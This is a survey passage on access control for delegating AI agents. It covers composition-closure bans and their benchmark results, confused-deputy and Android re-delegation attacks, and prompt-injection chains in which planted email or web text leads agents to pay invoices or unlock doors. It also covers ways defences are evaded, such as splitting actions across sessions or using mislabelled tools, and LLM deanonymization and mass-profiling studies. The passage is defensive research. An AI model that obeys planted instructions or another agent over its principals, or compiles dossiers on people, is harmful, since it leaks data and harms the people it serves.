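*Separation of duty* forbids any one person from carrying out every step of a sensitive job. A clerk who requests a payment, for instance, may not also approve it. The static form of the rule prevents anyone from holding both permissions, while the dynamic form lets a person hold both but not use them together. Muruaga notes that the American standard for role-based access control, which attaches permissions to job roles, includes a dynamic rule about which roles a user may activate in the same session.

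Under static separation, a parent has only one of the permissions, so it can't delegate both. Under dynamic separation, a parent like the assistant above has both and can delegate both, perhaps without passing on the rule that separates them. Even under static separation, a delegate may end up with both by getting the missing permission from somebody else.

Financial firms use a stricter rule that depends on what a person has already seen. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989), the typical user is a market analyst who advises companies and must not have inside information about two competitors. In the United Kingdom, the Stock Exchange's version of the rule had the force of law. The policy groups all files about one company into a *dataset*, and all datasets of competing companies into a *conflict of interest class*. An analyst may open a file only if it belongs to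 a dataset they have already opened or to a class in which they have opened nothing.

Suppose the system holds datasets on Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst may open any of them first. Once they open one oil company's dataset, they may no longer open the other's, but they may still open Bank A's, because banks and oil companies belong to different classes. The system enforces this with a second table, N, which starts out empty and records who has opened what.

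Brewer and Nash imagine that an analyst falls ill and a manager wants a colleague to take over the analyst's work on one company. The manager cannot tell whether this is safe from a list of the colleague's current permissions alone, because the list does not record whether the colleague has already opened a competitor's files.

A rule about which files analysts may open does not stop one analyst from copying information to where another can read it. For example, if one analyst has access to Oil Company A and Bank A, and another to Oil Company B and Bank A, the first can copy Oil Company A's plans into the bank's dataset, where the second can read them. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid an analyst to write to one company's dataset if they have opened, and can read, confidential information in another's. This is very restrictive, because an analyst who has read confidential information about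 both the bank and the oil company can write to neither dataset. Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) point out in *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* that the model can take write access away, so an analyst can lose permissions by opening a file.

Brewer and Nash also require the system to keep one history for each human user, rather than one for each program the user runs. Otherwise, an analyst could open one oil company's files in one program and its competitor's in another. Separate histories for each AI agent would allow the same evasion, since a parent agent can quickly create a delegate with an empty history.

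### Composition closure

Muruaga's *composition closure* applies a rule of this kind to types of action, such as "read" or "send externally", and passes it down a chain of delegates. Each party's scope includes a set of banned pairs of action types. Software outside the model lists the types already used in the session and refuses any proposed action whose type forms a banned pair with one on the list. The pairs have no order, which makes the rule stricter than Schneider's automaton. If reading and external sending are a banned pair, an agent that has sent an email may not read afterwards.

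Checking actions in pairs can miss an attack that takes several steps. Reading a confidential file and sending a document internally are an acceptable pair, but an agent might read the file, write its contents to another document, and send that document to a colleague. Muruaga therefore also allows bans on ordered sequences, such as read → write → send internally. The software refuses any action that would complete a banned sequence, even if the agent has done other things in between.

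While the permissions shrink at each hop, the bans accumulate. With R for permitted resources, A for types of action and D for classes of data, the parent's scope and the scope of the delegate's role combine into

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

If the parent's scope bans combining reading with external sending, and the delegate's role bans combining reading with deleting, both bans apply to the delegate. The delegate also inherits the session's history, so if the parent has read the records, the delegate may not send them externally.

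The *Composition Soundness* theorem states what the bans achieve. Suppose that every outcome the policy forbids requires at least one specific pair of action types, and that X contains such a pair for each outcome. Then no sequence of individually admissible acts can produce a forbidden outcome. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that an admissible sequence does produce a forbidden outcome.
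2. The sequence must then contain both types in some pair that the outcome requires and X bans.
3. One of the two actions came later. When the agent proposed it, the type of the other was already on the list.
4. The software would therefore have refused the later action, so the sequence was not admissible after all.

This theorem is about outcomes, though only ones that the policy names, whereas Blast Radius Monotonicity limits a set of resources. It explicitly assumes that the bans are complete, that they don't change during the session, and that the software checks actions one at a time. If two delegates proposed a read and a send together, and the software checked both before recording either, both would pass.

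Completeness is the hardest condition to meet. If an agent can leak records either by reading and emailing them or by reading them and posting them on a web page, neither pair of actions is necessary for the leak, since either is enough. A list that bans only reading with emailing leaves the other route open, so X has to cover every route to each outcome. Under Muruaga's procedure, the writer of the list should include all of an outcome's pairs, but must first think of the outcomes and the routes. Muruaga says that the resulting score measures coverage of the listed outcomes, not of every harmful sequence.

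Some tasks require both actions in a dangerous pair. The complaints delegate has to read records and write to a folder, so banning that combination would prevent the overnight leak but also the summary. For such cases, the person who starts a session can lift the ban on a pair by declaring a task that needs both types of action. For example, an agent that must email a customer her own record needs to read and to send externally. Lifting the ban for this task also removes its protection against the agent sending the record to somebody else, and the theorem then covers only the remaining bans.

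### What the tests measured

Muruaga tested the design without a live model on InjecAgent and a second public collection of attacks, Agent Security Bench (ASB). For InjecAgent, the software received a record of an agent's earlier steps and either blocked or allowed the attacker's next call. Every attack counts as a success when there is no defence, so the starting rate is 100%. Muruaga then repeated the test with one banned pair removed.

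| Attacks that succeed | No defence | Full list | One pair removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: data stealing (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |
| ASB: stealthy (200 cases) | 100% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| ASB: disruptive (200 cases) | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The zero for data stealing follows from the theorem, since correct software must block every case if the list contains the right pairs. The result therefore confirms that the software works and that the list fits the benchmark. The last column is more informative about real deployments, where no one can check a list against all future attacks. A single omission from the list let through about 217 of the 544 data-stealing attacks and all 200 disruptive ones.

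The remaining direct-harm attacks are single acts, so no ban on combinations can stop them. The successful stealthy attacks use two kinds of tool, DataExfiltrationTool and DataExportTool, which the classifier had labelled "write". If it had labelled them "send externally", an existing ban would have caught both. A ban on types of action therefore also depends on every tool being labelled with the right type.

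In a third test, Muruaga used live agents from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. To imitate a fully compromised model, the test inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one. The success rate of attacks that aimed to send out data or money fell from between 75% and 100%, depending on the domain, to zero. In the office tasks, this was only partly due to composition closure, because checks on approvals and on the declared task also helped to block the attacks. Across all kinds of attack, 18 of 609 still succeeded. Four of these deleted files after reading, a pair of actions that wasn't on the list. The other 14 used the same type of action as the legitimate task.

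The protection made the agents less useful. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task 13.9 percentage points less often when the software refused every action that needed approval. The loss was 8.6 points when Muruaga simulated a person who gave approval. With simulated approval, success on office tasks fell from 96.2% to 86.7%, while success on travel tasks hardly changed. These losses come from all six of the design's checks together, so they don't show how much composition closure alone reduces task completion.

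Muruaga also compared the design with Progent, a system in which an operator writes rules for each tool. With hand-written rules, Progent stopped every attack in the comparison too, and agents' task completion rate was 1.6 points higher on average, which Muruaga treats as a tie. Banning pairs is therefore not the only way to get such results.

Muruaga also devised attacks for an adversary who knows the whole design. The software blocked 23 of the 24 variants that aimed at a forbidden outcome, including an eight-step attack padded with harmless actions. The other variant succeeded because it split the reading and the sending across two sessions, and the software keeps a history only within a single session. Muruaga has no data from real deployments, and no outside team has attacked the system, so the tests provide little evidence of how complete a list would be in a company whose attackers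 can choose new routes.

### Older policies based on history

Muruaga presents composition closure, a constraint on combinations of action types, as a new building block. Muruaga writes that role-based access control, attribute-based access control and OAuth lack such a constraint, and knows of none in current security systems for agents. Muruaga also discusses the Chinese Wall and dynamic separation of duty, and correctly observes that they restrict datasets and roles instead of types of action.

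*History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, 1998) describes Deeds, a system that restricts combinations of action types in Java programs that a browser downloads from the web. One of its policies lets a program open local files for reading only if it has not opened a network connection, and open a connection only if it has not opened a local file. Deeds enforces this policy from outside the program and needs to store only two yes-or-no values to do so.

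Another Deeds policy sorts programs by their behaviour. A program that connects to a remote site counts as a browser and may no longer open local files it did not create. A program that edits local files counts as an editor and may no longer connect to remote sites. Edjlali and colleagues also saw that the history had to carry over from one program to the next, since an attacker could run several programs in turn, each making only permitted requests.

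Bans on doing actions in a particular order also have precedents. One is Schneider's "No Send after FileRead", and his framework covers longer sequences. Abadi and Fournet's *Access Control based on Execution History* (2003) likewise makes the rights of a piece of code depend on what ran before it.

Even the union of bans at each hop resembles earlier work. Schneider observes that several monitors watching the same program together enforce all of their rules. In Deeds, several policies can be active at once, and any one of them can veto a request. Muruaga cites none of these three papers. For AI agents, *Toward a Science of Intent* had already stated in April 2026 that individually authorised steps can be jointly prohibited, though as a formal property rather than as a list of bans with a procedure for writing them.

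Muruaga's claim is therefore defensible only in its narrow wording, since Schneider's automata and Deeds are neither role-based access control nor OAuth, and they predate AI agents. Muruaga's treatment of delegation is more original. Deeds keeps histories for programs, and Brewer and Nash keep them for people, but neither passes bans and history down a chain in which each delegate can appoint another.

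## Indirect effects through other people and programs

Bans and histories passed down a delegation chain bind only the parties in that chain. The program that copies the company's shared folder to its website each night is outside the chain because nobody gave it the complaints task, so it breaks no rule when it publishes whatever is in the folder. An owner has to check such a program's permissions as well as the delegate's to find out what the delegate can cause through it.

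### De jure and de facto transfer

*The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) distinguishes two ways for a user to get information. In *de jure* acquisition, the user has permission to read the information and reads it. In *de facto* acquisition, the user gets the information, usually with other people's help, without necessarily ever having that permission. Earlier models, including the Take-Grant model that the paper extends, traced only the movement of permissions and so missed de facto acquisition.

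In their example, two users, Baker and Charlie, each have a personal file and can both read and write a shared mailbox file. Baker asks Charlie to copy the contents of Charlie's file into the mailbox, then reads them there. Baker never gets permission to read Charlie's file. He has only a copy, which may be incomplete and will not change when Charlie updates the original.

A third user, Abel, has the right to take any of Baker's permissions. Abel takes the permission to read the mailbox (a de jure step) and then reads Charlie's file there (a de facto step). Charlie may have believed that only Baker would see the file. People can therefore help pass on information without knowing who will receive it.

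### Four rules and a test

Bishop and Snyder represent the system as a graph. Its points are *subjects*, which can act (such as users), and *objects*, which cannot (such as files). Arrows show who may read or write what. Four rules add *implicit* arrows, which show that information could flow from a point z to a point x even though x has no permission to read z.

| Rule | Existing arrows | Must be subjects | How x learns what z holds |
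|---|---|---|---|
| Post | x reads y, z writes y | x and z | z leaves information in y, where x reads it |
| Pass | y writes x, y reads z | y | y copies information from z into x |
| Spy | x reads y, y reads z | x and y | x watches y while y reads z |
| Find | y writes x, z writes y | y and z | z puts information in y, and y passes it to x |

The rules can use implicit arrows as well as real ones, so short flows join into long ones. Bishop and Snyder proved exactly when information can reach a party p from a source q under these rules. Either p has permission to read q, or there is an *admissible path* p = v₀, v₁, …, vₖ = q, in which every link from vᵢ₋₁ to vᵢ meets one of two conditions:

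- vᵢ₋₁ may read vᵢ, and vᵢ₋₁ is a subject.
- vᵢ may write to vᵢ₋₁, and vᵢ is a subject.

Each link therefore needs someone at one end who can move information a step closer to p. Two neighbouring files on a path block it, because neither can read or write. The proof starts with the four kinds of two-link path, one for each rule, and extends to longer paths by induction.

A computer can search for an admissible path from p to q by following valid links outward from p, one step at a time, until it reaches q or has no points left to visit. The search time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, but in less restricted models no algorithm can answer every question about who may acquire a permission.

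Subjects can also transfer both permissions and information. In another of Bishop and Snyder's graphs, p cannot read anything at first. A subject x may read a file y and grant permissions to p, while a subject z may write to y and take permissions from s, who can read q. Neither kind of transfer alone can get the contents of q to p. But x can give p permission to read y, and z can take permission to read q from s, then copy q into y, where p can read it. A longer set of conditions covers such mixed cases, and a program can check those conditions in linear time too.

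### The complaints delegate as a graph

The complaints example needs one more subject, a member of the public who visits the website. The path from the visitor to the customer records is

visitor → website ← copying program → folder ← delegate → records,

where a right-pointing arrow means "may read" and a left-pointing arrow means that the party on the right may write to the object on the left. Four steps establish the flow:

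1. By *post*, the visitor can learn what the copying program passes on, because it writes to the website and the visitor reads the site.
2. By *spy*, the visitor can learn what is in the folder, because the copying program reads it.
3. By *post*, the visitor can learn what the delegate passes on, because the delegate writes to the folder.
4. By *spy*, the visitor can learn what is in the records, because the delegate reads them.

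The assistant may also read the records and write to the folder, which creates a second path. If the company removes the delegate from the graph and searches again, it will still find the path through the assistant. Removing the copying program's permission to write to the website cuts both paths.

The answer depends on how the company classifies the copying program. Bishop and Snyder leave such choices to the analyst, and suggest that a program known not to spread information could count as passive. An administrator who thinks of the nightly copy as infrastructure might draw it as an object. The search would then find no path, even though no permission had changed.

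The test also assumes that everyone cooperates, but Charlie might refuse to post his file. Bishop and Snyder suggest counting how many subjects have to cooperate, since a large group is harder to enlist, and Bishop (1996), in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, worked out how many actors are necessary and sufficient. Such a count can understate the danger from automatic programs. The leak needs both the delegate and the copying program, but the copying program runs automatically every night, so nobody has to enlist it.

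Bishop and Snyder call their rules "a representative sample" of possible transfers, so a real system may allow others. They also show that swapping "read" and "write" throughout reverses the test, so that it checks whether p can get information into q. This matters more than leakage if the danger is a false payment or a damaged file.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about damage to a file at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, which translates programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files in that directory. SYSX also held the billing records, in a file called BILL.

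A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the bills with its debugging output.

The compiler had permissions from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which to use when it opened a file. A *deputy* is a party that uses its own permissions at another's request. Hardy's deputy, the compiler, is "confused" because it carried out a user's request with a permission that Tymshare had given it for statistics.

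Hardy considers several repairs. Limiting the compiler's writes to the user's own directory would have blocked output that users had good reasons to send elsewhere. Blocking all writes to SYSX might have stopped users who had legitimate access to files there. Blocking writes only to BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed and required a change whenever someone added one. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two sources of permission, but some programs soon needed more than two.

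The compiler's output code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but Hardy says that it became wrong when Tymshare later let the compiler write in SYSX. That change gave users a way to destroy the bills, even though no user's permissions changed.

When a delegate calls a deputy, the delegate's permission list may contain only an entry such as "run the compiler". The effect of that entry depends on what the deputy can do and which requests it accepts. Cutting the list from fifty entries to just "run the compiler" does not protect the billing file BILL if the compiler can overwrite that file at the delegate's request.

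The parent can usually run the compiler too, so the delegate gains an advantage over the parent only if the deputy accepts requests from the delegate but not from the parent, as the publishing program with an account check does.

### Android apps that act for other apps

On an Android phone, each app has its own permissions and can send messages to other apps. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) investigated whether an app without a permission could get the effects of that permission by asking an app that had it. Some of these requests are intended. For example, when someone taps a phone number on a web page, the browser passes it to the phone app, which shows the number to the user before dialling. The danger comes from apps that act on requests without involving the user.

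Felt and colleagues examined 872 apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They read the file in which each app declares its permissions and the components that other apps may contact. They counted an app as at risk if it had sensitive permissions and an unprotected component that could run in the background. They found 320 such apps (37%), including 11 of the 16 core apps.

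An app may also check at runtime who is calling it, and this check would not appear in the declaration. In a random sample of 50 apps with public components, only one used such a check to protect a component of the kind Felt and colleagues were counting.

An app at risk does not necessarily have a flaw, so the researchers traced the core apps' code from public entry points to protected functions and tested the paths they found. They built working attacks on 15 vulnerabilities in five core apps, and none of the attacks gave the user any visible sign. An app with no permissions could switch Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off by sending the Settings app the same messages that its own buttons send. Another attack made the clock app sound an alarm and vibrate until the user shut the app down.

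The tracing program could not follow every call, so it may have missed flaws in the core apps. The results do not show how many of the other 309 at-risk apps had flaws.

Felt and colleagues then built a defence called *IPC Inspection*. When a requester R sends a message to a deputy D, the phone reduces D's current permissions to those that both apps have:

P(D) becomes P(D) ∩ P(R).

A deputy can then do for a requester only what the requester's own permissions allow. This restriction stopped all the attacks Felt and colleagues had found, but an app that needs a deputy's help must now have the deputy's permissions too, even if it never uses them directly. Developers would have to ask users for more permissions. To avoid this, Felt and colleagues suggest asking the user to approve a request when it arises.

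IPC Inspection does not reduce an app's permissions when the app receives a reply to its own request, because otherwise a powerful app would lose permissions whenever it used a less powerful one. A malicious reply can therefore still cause the powerful app to misuse its permissions.

### Passing a role to a cloud service

Cloud customers can create new deputies as well as call existing ones. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lets a customer attach a *role*, a named set of permissions, to a service such as a rented server. Programs on the server can then use those permissions. To attach a role, a user needs a permission called PassRole.

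Suppose a delegate may not read customer records but may start a server, choose its program and pass it any role. If one of those roles includes permission to read the records, the delegate can start a server with that role and have its program read them. This is not a confused deputy problem, because the server does what the delegate set it up to do.

PassRole can break the rule of attenuation, because a user can pass a role without holding its permissions. AWS therefore advises administrators not to let users pass roles that grant more than those users already have. AWS also warns in a second post that letting someone pass any role could lead to unintended privilege escalation. An owner can see PassRole in the delegate's list of permissions, but has to look up every role it covers to know what the delegate can do with it.

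### Prompt injection as a deputy problem

An AI agent that reads its user's email has some or all of the user's permissions and takes in text written by strangers. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends treating prompt injection as an attack on an "inherently confusable deputy". In SQL injection, an attacker enters text that a database runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, but a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text and predicts what comes next. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC's view that, for this reason, prompt injection may never be completely preventable.

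*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares agents with Hardy's compiler. An agent's response to a request is partly a matter of chance, and its permissions may come from a chain of people, programs and other agents. The attacker's request also arrives inside a document or email instead of as a direct call. The paper traces an attack in which a summary of invoices leads to a payment:

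1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message from an outsider.
3. Text in the message asks for a payment.
4. The agent passes this request to a finance agent, without saying that the user had allowed only reading.
5. A payment tool receives a valid credential and pays.
6. The payment service can confirm which agent called it, but not that an outsider's message caused the call.

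The outsider only needed to be able to send an email. Bishop and Snyder's reversed test would find the path, because the outsider can write to the inbox, the first agent reads the inbox and writes to the finance agent, and the finance agent can write to the payment system. A company with this arrangement should assume that anyone who can email that inbox may be able to trigger a payment.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the more general problem. An agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it to act, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. According to the report, language models are especially prone to this because developers do not generally train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. In a variant that resembles passing a role, the first agent sets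 up and launches a new agent to do what the first is not permitted to do.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates the attack in a simulated home. A user installs a third-party search agent with hidden instructions to broadcast messages to the other agents. The messages cause the agent that controls the door lock to use its unlocking tool. A search agent without hidden instructions can cause the same result if it retrieves a web page with a planted instruction to ask the lock agent to unlock the door. The paper found that the weakness is widespread among leading multi-agent systems.

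Reid and colleagues recommend giving each delegate narrower permissions and checking authorisation again at every privileged act. Narrowing the search agent's permissions does not help if that agent can still message the lock agent, which gets its permissions from the homeowner, not the search agent. Checking authorisation again could stop the attack, but only if whoever checks can tell what the homeowner wanted.

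A delegate's closest deputy is often its parent. The complaints delegate cannot send email, but it reports to an assistant that can. If a customer's complaint contains planted instructions, the delegate may copy them into its summary, and the assistant may follow them and email the records to a stranger. IPC Inspection would not prevent this, because the summary is a reply. The assistant was already able to email the records, so the effect does not exceed the parent's permissions, but removing email from the delegate's permissions has not kept the records inside the company.

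*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) offers a formal definition of these attacks. With R for the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource, an agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to do so. The definition is easy to check but too broad. A bank's customers cannot read its database directly, yet the bank wants its software to look up their balances for them. This lookup also meets the definition, because it too depends on a permission that only the deputy has. The two cases differ in what the database's owner meant to allow, which R does not record. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) includes intention in its definition: "The agent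 is authorized; the use is not intended."

### Parisel's influence graph

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a graph that companies can use to look for dangerous connections between agents before anything goes wrong. An arrow runs from agent U to agent V only if two conditions hold. First, the agents must *meet*, meaning that U can write to a resource that V can read, or that the two can message each other. Parisel treats messaging as two-way because a delegate's reply can carry planted text back to its parent. Second, the *influence potential* Φ(U → V) must be at least θ, a threshold the company chooses.

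The potential depends on how far apart the agents' resources are in the company's structure. For two actions a and b on different resources, the distance is

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D+1).

D is the depth in the company's organisation chart of the smallest unit that contains both resources. F ranges from 1 to 2 and depends on the more sensitive resource. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero. If U and V share a resource, Φ(U → V) is the greatest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. If they can message each other, Φ(U → V) is at least the greatest distance between any action of U and any action of V.

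An agent's *effective autonomy* is its own set of actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. In one of Parisel's examples, one agent requests the release of a resource and another decides on the request. The requester writes a market-risk report and adds evidence to a queue that the decider reads. The decider also reads an engineering policy and writes its decisions to a queue that the requester reads. The threshold is 0.21875.

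| Possible arrow | Meeting place | Resources furthest apart | Φ | Arrow drawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester → decider | Evidence queue | Finance report and engineering policy | 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 | Yes |
| Decider → requester | Decision queue | Decision queue and requested release, both in Finance Controls | 1.75 × 1/128 ≈ 0.014 | No |

The requester cannot approve anything itself, but its effective autonomy includes the decider's permission to write decisions. The company's policy separately records that these decisions control the release. Parisel calls this combination *decision manipulation* because an agent can influence the agent that decides on its access. Reviewing either agent's permissions alone would probably not reveal it.

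An arrow shows exposure, which Parisel distinguishes from "direct data flow, provenance, command authority, or realized execution". The decider may ignore misleading evidence. On a longer path, each pair of agents may share a different resource, so what the first agent writes may never affect the last. A company should therefore treat an action in an agent's effective autonomy as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the agent can bring it about.

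The graph can also miss real routes, including the complaints leak. Suppose the company counts the copying program as an agent. The shared folder is the only thing the delegate can write and the only thing the program can read. The greatest distance is therefore zero, and with any threshold above zero there is no arrow. The calculation does not include the program's permission to write to the website, which makes the leak possible. Parisel leaves the interaction at a shared resource to ordinary access controls, but in this case those controls allow it. Bishop and Snyder's search finds the leak without any scores.

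### Passing the permission together with the name

Designers of capability systems argue that deputies become confused because a request names an object without giving permission to use it. Under Hardy's solution, the compiler's user would pass a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a user without a capability for BILL could not ask the compiler to write there. The compiler would hold its own capability for the statistics file and use it only for statistics. cp and cat differ in the same way, since cp receives names and looks up the files itself, while cat receives files that are already open.

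Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call a permission *ambient* if a program exercises it without selecting it. Hardy's compiler could not tell its permissions apart, so it could not use each only for its intended purpose. Capabilities let a program separate its permissions in this way but do not force it to. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs, and that a program that tries every capability it has until one works may still be a confused deputy.

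Felt and colleagues rejected capabilities as a defence for Android because a careless developer could write a deputy that uses its own capabilities when it should use the requester's. The Settings app, for instance, would be safe only if its developer had made it require a Wi-Fi capability from any app that asked it to change the Wi-Fi setting.

In an AI agent, the language model may choose which capability to use. Suppose an outsider emails the assistant asking it to send the customer records to the outsider's address. The outsider can legitimately supply a capability for that mailbox, but not one for the records. A program written as Hardy proposes would use only the capabilities supplied with the request, so it could not read the records. The assistant, however, already has a capability for the records from its user. If the model chooses when to use that capability, planted text may lead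 it to do so for the outsider. The Record, a news site, reports the NCSC's warning that the traditional remedies for confused deputies do not apply to language models.

One response is to tie each capability to a purpose and check that purpose when the agent acts. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes such purpose-bound capabilities and gives a condition under which a proposed leak cannot go ahead. The check still depends on someone stating the purpose narrowly enough. A purpose such as "answering customer email" would cover the outsider's request as well as a real complaint.

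Capabilities also don't prevent harm when the deputy is not confused. The nightly copying program could hold exactly two capabilities, one to read the folder and one to write to the website, use each for its intended purpose, and still make the customer records public by morning.

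## Small permitted amounts that add up

The nightly copying program turns one careless act by the delegate into a large leak. A delegate can also cause a large effect without such a program, by repeating a small act. An agent that may look up any one customer's address can look up every address, and an agent that may pay small invoices can pay many of them. *Aggregation* is the adding up of small permitted amounts into a large effect. Banning certain pairs of acts often fails to prevent it, since the acts may all be of one type. The amounts can add up across pieces of data, over time, or across several delegates.

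### Secrets that follow from permitted data

People can often use a database to work out facts they have no permission to read. Database researchers call this the *inference problem*. Suppose a payroll system hides individual salaries but reports the total for each department. In May a department has five employees and a total of $300,000. In June a sixth person joins and the total rises to $372,000. If nobody got a raise, anyone with permission to read the totals can subtract one from the other and learn that the new employee earns $72,000.

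The leak happens without any protection mechanism failing. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues explain in a report for the US National Computer Security Center that it comes from the meaning of the data. People also draw on knowledge that no database holds, such as common sense and familiarity with the business. An access matrix can record who may read the totals, but it can't record what those people will conclude from them.

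Some collections are more sensitive than any single item in them, sometimes because they reveal how the items are linked. An employee's name and a salary figure may each be harmless alone, but the company wants to hide which salary goes with which name. A designer can protect that link by restricting the table that joins names to salaries.

Sometimes pieces of information reveal a secret only when someone has enough of them. Ashby and colleagues call this *cardinal aggregation*. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's phone book, where each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Another example is a list of faults in a communications network. An attacker gains little from knowing about one or two broken circuits, but one who knows about all of them may see that the network temporarily depends on a single link.

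Permissions are poorly suited to limiting how much someone reads. Staff who need to look up individual numbers must be able to read any entry, which also lets them read every entry one at a time. When Ashby and colleagues wrote, researchers were still looking for effective ways to enforce limits on quantity, and some considered such policies unsound. It is also hard to say how many entries are too many. In *Executive Order 13526* (2009), Obama let officials classify a collection of unclassified items only if the items together reveal a damaging association that they do not reveal individually. Motro, Marks and Jajodia similarly argue in *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (1994) that owners should be able to name the specific secrets they want to protect from too much disclosure.

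A system could keep each user's query history and refuse any query whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a secret. According to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, this is resource-intensive and fails when users collude, since two colleagues can each ask for half of the secret.

### How few facts identify a person

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes how Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. The list gave each voter's name, address, postal code, birth date and sex. Many American states were also collecting hospital records that left out names but often included postal code, birth date and sex. Anyone with both files could use these shared details to match names to diagnoses.

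The match works because each added field multiplies the number of possible combinations. Cambridge had 54,805 voters but 365,000 possible combinations: 5 postal codes × 2 sexes × 365 birthdays × 100 birth years. Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that birth date, sex and five-digit postal code together were likely to single out 87% of Americans.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain why these figures differed from Sweeney's, because Sweeney's paper did not describe the method in enough detail. By either estimate, the three facts identify most Americans.

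Golle also calculated how much each detail of the birth date adds:

| Known along with sex and postal code | Share of Americans identified |
|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.2% |
| Year and month | 4.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% |

If n people share a sex, postal code and birth year, and birthdays fall evenly over the year, the chance that no one else in the group shares a given person's birthday is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. For Americans under 50, the median group has about 200 people, so the chance is 58%. A form that asks for the day and month of birth as well as the year therefore removes most people's anonymity, even though nearly a million Americans share any given birthday.

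### Identifying people from scattered posts

Sweeney's method needs tables with matching columns, but language models can do something similar with ordinary writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and misidentified 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

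People who publish a link to their real names are probably easier to find than people who are hiding. A smaller test used real redacted interviews in which scientists discussed their work. The agent appeared to identify 9 of 33, though Lermen and colleagues had to judge the matches by hand.

They also built a system in which a model extracts clues from the posts, a search finds similar profiles, and a model then reasons about the best candidates and rates its confidence. When tuned so that 99% of its identifications were correct, the system matched 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older method. Without the reasoning stage, it matched only 4.4%, so most of the gain came from weighing the clues together.

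A skilled investigator could use the same clues, but seldom has time to do so for an ordinary person. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that compiles a dossier from sources anyone can query. It matched professional investigators in answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, at one eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers estimated that their dossiers would have taken a person a median of 30 hours to compile. One dossier listed a relationship that possibly began in 2017 alongside an earlier one that lasted from 2017 to 2019. The volunteer confirmed that this revealed an infidelity they had thought well hidden.

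An entry such as "search the web" gives little hint of this. A parent with the same entry could in principle compile the same dossier, but few people would spend 30 hours on it, and almost nobody would do so for thousands of strangers.

Removing web access does not always help either, because models have already been trained on much public writing. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text with no tools and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. It also identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. Accuracy depended on how much of the author's other writing the model had seen, so people who publish little are safer.

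### Agents that each reveal a harmless piece

A company may divide its data among several agents so that none of them holds anything sensitive. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether an attacker could infer sensitive information by combining the agents' answers. In one of their examples, one agent has the name for each customer number, another has purchase records, and a third has insurance claims. The attacker learns from their answers that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and concludes that he is worried about his heart.

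The study used 119 scenarios with both sensitive and harmless questions, each of which needed answers from several agents. The attacker was always the model Qwen3-32B, and it received a correct plan for what to ask. Patil and colleagues varied the model that ran the defending agents, along with their defence:

- *Reasoning only*: each defender thinks step by step but knows only its own data.
- *List and history*: each defender also sees a list of sensitive combinations and past queries.
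- *Theory of mind*: each defender also estimates what the questioner already knows and wants.
- *Self-voting*: one defender votes several times and refuses if any vote is to refuse.
- *Shared consensus*: the defenders pool their histories and vote, and any one of them can block an answer.

Each cell below shows the percentage of sensitive questions on which the attacker failed, then the percentage of harmless questions that succeeded.

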